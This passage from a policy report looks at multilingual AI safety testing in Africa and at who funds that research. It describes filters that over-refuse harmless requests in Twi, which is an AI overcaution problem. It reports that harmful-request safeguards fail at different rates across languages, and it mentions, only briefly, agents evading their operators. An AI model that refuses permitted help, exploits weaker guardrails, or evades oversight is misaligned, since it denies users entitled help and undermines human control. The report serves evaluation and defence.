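| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 |

The gap in scores between English and the African languages is about 2 points for the best model and 44 for the worst. It is widest in small open-weight models, which a start-up or university can run with little computing power. These models are also the least able to help with a weapon or a major cyberattack, so the scores are better evidence of everyday danger to African users than of catastrophic risk.

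Azime and colleagues also found that weak models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their answers were garbled or incomplete. An automatic count could mistake these answers for refusals. Testers who cannot read Oromo would have no warning that the model might give useful answers to the same requests as its Oromo improves.

Some of the filters that developers use to screen requests flagged harmless ones as dangerous. This raises a question of fairness, because users who write in Twi would be refused ordinary help more often than those who write in English.

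The results have two weaknesses. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the answers, including those of another OpenAI model, although people checked a sample. Grok 3, an American model, wrote the scenarios, and the researchers chose it partly because other models lacked recent information about the countries or refused to write about sensitive subjects. Native speakers could reject a false scenario, but they could not add local dangers that Grok had omitted.

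Safeguards do not always weaken outside English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1.9 million responses to harmful requests in ten languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. Of the 61 combinations of model and settings tested, 22 failed more often in English than in languages with little digital text, including all 16 Grok combinations and all four from DeepSeek. OpenAI's GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

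Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages, and found that it had in only 2.2% of cases. The two studies are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues mostly tested large commercial models, and the commercial models in *AfriGuard* also had small gaps. A regulator has to test the particular model in its country's language, because it cannot assume that the model will be weaker or stronger in that language.

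Zhang and colleagues also found that answers in less-resourced languages varied more when they repeated a request. A single trial in Javanese could therefore give a false result, so a proper test needs repeated trials.

Kenya has already taken part in this kind of work through the international network's joint test in ten languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the aim as a better, shared way to test models across languages. Vij (2026) lists the ten languages, of which Kiswahili was the only one of African origin. The test also included Telugu, which tens of millions of Indians speak, although India was not among the governments named as taking part.

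According to the Frontier Model Forum, automatic grading in that exercise differed materially from the judgement of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Governments without frontier companies can therefore contribute by providing people to assess answers in local languages. Britain's institute has more computers than Kenya's government, but it needs Kenyans to judge whether an answer in Kiswahili is a refusal, a mistake or a set of usable instructions. On the tests of participation and capacity, this role suits most signatories better than having their own laboratory.

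The work can also be fairly cheap. Azime and colleagues used three annotators and a coordinator for each language, then trained a filter with 270 million parameters that spotted harmful requests about as well as some models 30 times its size. A ministry could run a filter this small on modest equipment.

Only a few African languages are ready for safety tests. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the continent's languages into four levels based on available text, model performance, number of speakers, and whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy. It places 58 languages in the top three levels. The rest of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages need basic support first. This is a sensible way to choose where to begin, but it means that speakers of the smallest languages, whom AI systems probably serve worst,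 will wait longest for tests.

Language testing covers only part of the frontier agenda. It can show whether a model refuses a request in Yorùbá for help poisoning someone, but it takes other tests to show whether the model knows enough to help build a biological weapon or whether an AI agent would evade its operators. A government could enthusiastically support multilingual testing and still have no view on loss of control.

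### A small circle with foreign money

Sceptics can point out that the same few people, many with foreign backing, produce most of this work. Cecil Abungu and Joanna Wiaterek co-wrote both the African agenda and the brief on the Africa AI Council, and Abungu also led the 2024 paper on why the Global South should care about highly capable AI. Samuel Segun, the lead author of the African agenda, also co-wrote *AfriGuard*, whose categories draw on that agenda. Segun and colleagues acknowledge that diaspora experts, academics and civil society groups do much of Africa's safety work.

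The money comes largely from abroad. Canada's International Development Research Centre and British development funds paid for the African agenda through the AI4D programme, and one of the agenda's 25 authors works for the Canadian centre. Google's philanthropic arm helped pay for *AfriGuard*, which tests Google's models. In AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*, a senior British official welcomed the new hub as a possible "centre of gravity" for African-led research. Britain also started the summit series, so a critic could see the hub as a way to export Britain's agenda.

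The content of the African agenda is the best reply to the suggestion that its researchers were merely repeating the fears of sponsors such as Britain. Segun and colleagues list foreign influence, including that of American and Chinese technology companies, among the risks, and give more space to electronic waste than to machines escaping control. They also strongly criticize African governments' use of surveillance. If they had merely been repeating their sponsors' fears, they would have written something closer to the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul statement.

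Foreign funding is also common in African research, including in Kenya, so a rule that excluded foreign-funded work would leave out critics of the frontier agenda as well as its supporters. *AfriGuard* relied on 30 named native speakers who could reject the software's output, and anyone can check its results, regardless of who funded them.

These replies defend the quality of the work better than they show local support for it. Accurate measurement of safeguards in Hausa is useful to Nigeria whoever pays for it, but it does not show that Nigerians asked for the work. Support would be much clearer if a government funded some of the work itself. The cheapest things to fund would be the African Union's annual conference, which its members have already endorsed on paper, and a few salaried language testers in Nairobi or Abuja.
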